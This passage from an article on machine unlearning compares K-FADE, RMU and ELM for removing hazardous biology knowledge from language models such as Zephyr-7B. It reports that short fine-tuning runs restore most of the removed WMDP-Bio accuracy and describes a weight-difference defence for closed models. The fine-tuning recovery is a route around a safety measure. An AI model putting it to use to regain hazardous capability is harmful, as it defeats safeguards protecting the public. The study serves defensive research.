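The matrix G measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the model's outputs on retain text. Multiplying by its inverse favours changes that have little effect on those outputs. On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than RMU did.

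None of the three methods compared, K-FADE, RMU and erasure of language memory (ELM), resisted fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 200 steps, with eight examples per step, on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. Nearly all the lost biology accuracy returned. Even Wikipedia text restored the original score for RMU and ELM. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia text but not against biology papers, and McKinney and colleagues say it doesn't effectively defend models whose weights are public.

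K-FADE may be more useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model. The company can save the difference between the original and unlearned weights and add it again after each customer fine-tunes the model. This restored part of the unlearning even after training on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM.

The two 2026 studies are consistent with each other. Plain RMU failed against fine-tuning in both, but the February study did not test MCU, CIR or MLP breaking, and it used a different base model and different attack data. Neither study included RMU-LAT. The results for MCU with CIR suggest that unlearning after pretraining can be made more durable, but they don't show whether adding a latent attacker would improve it further.
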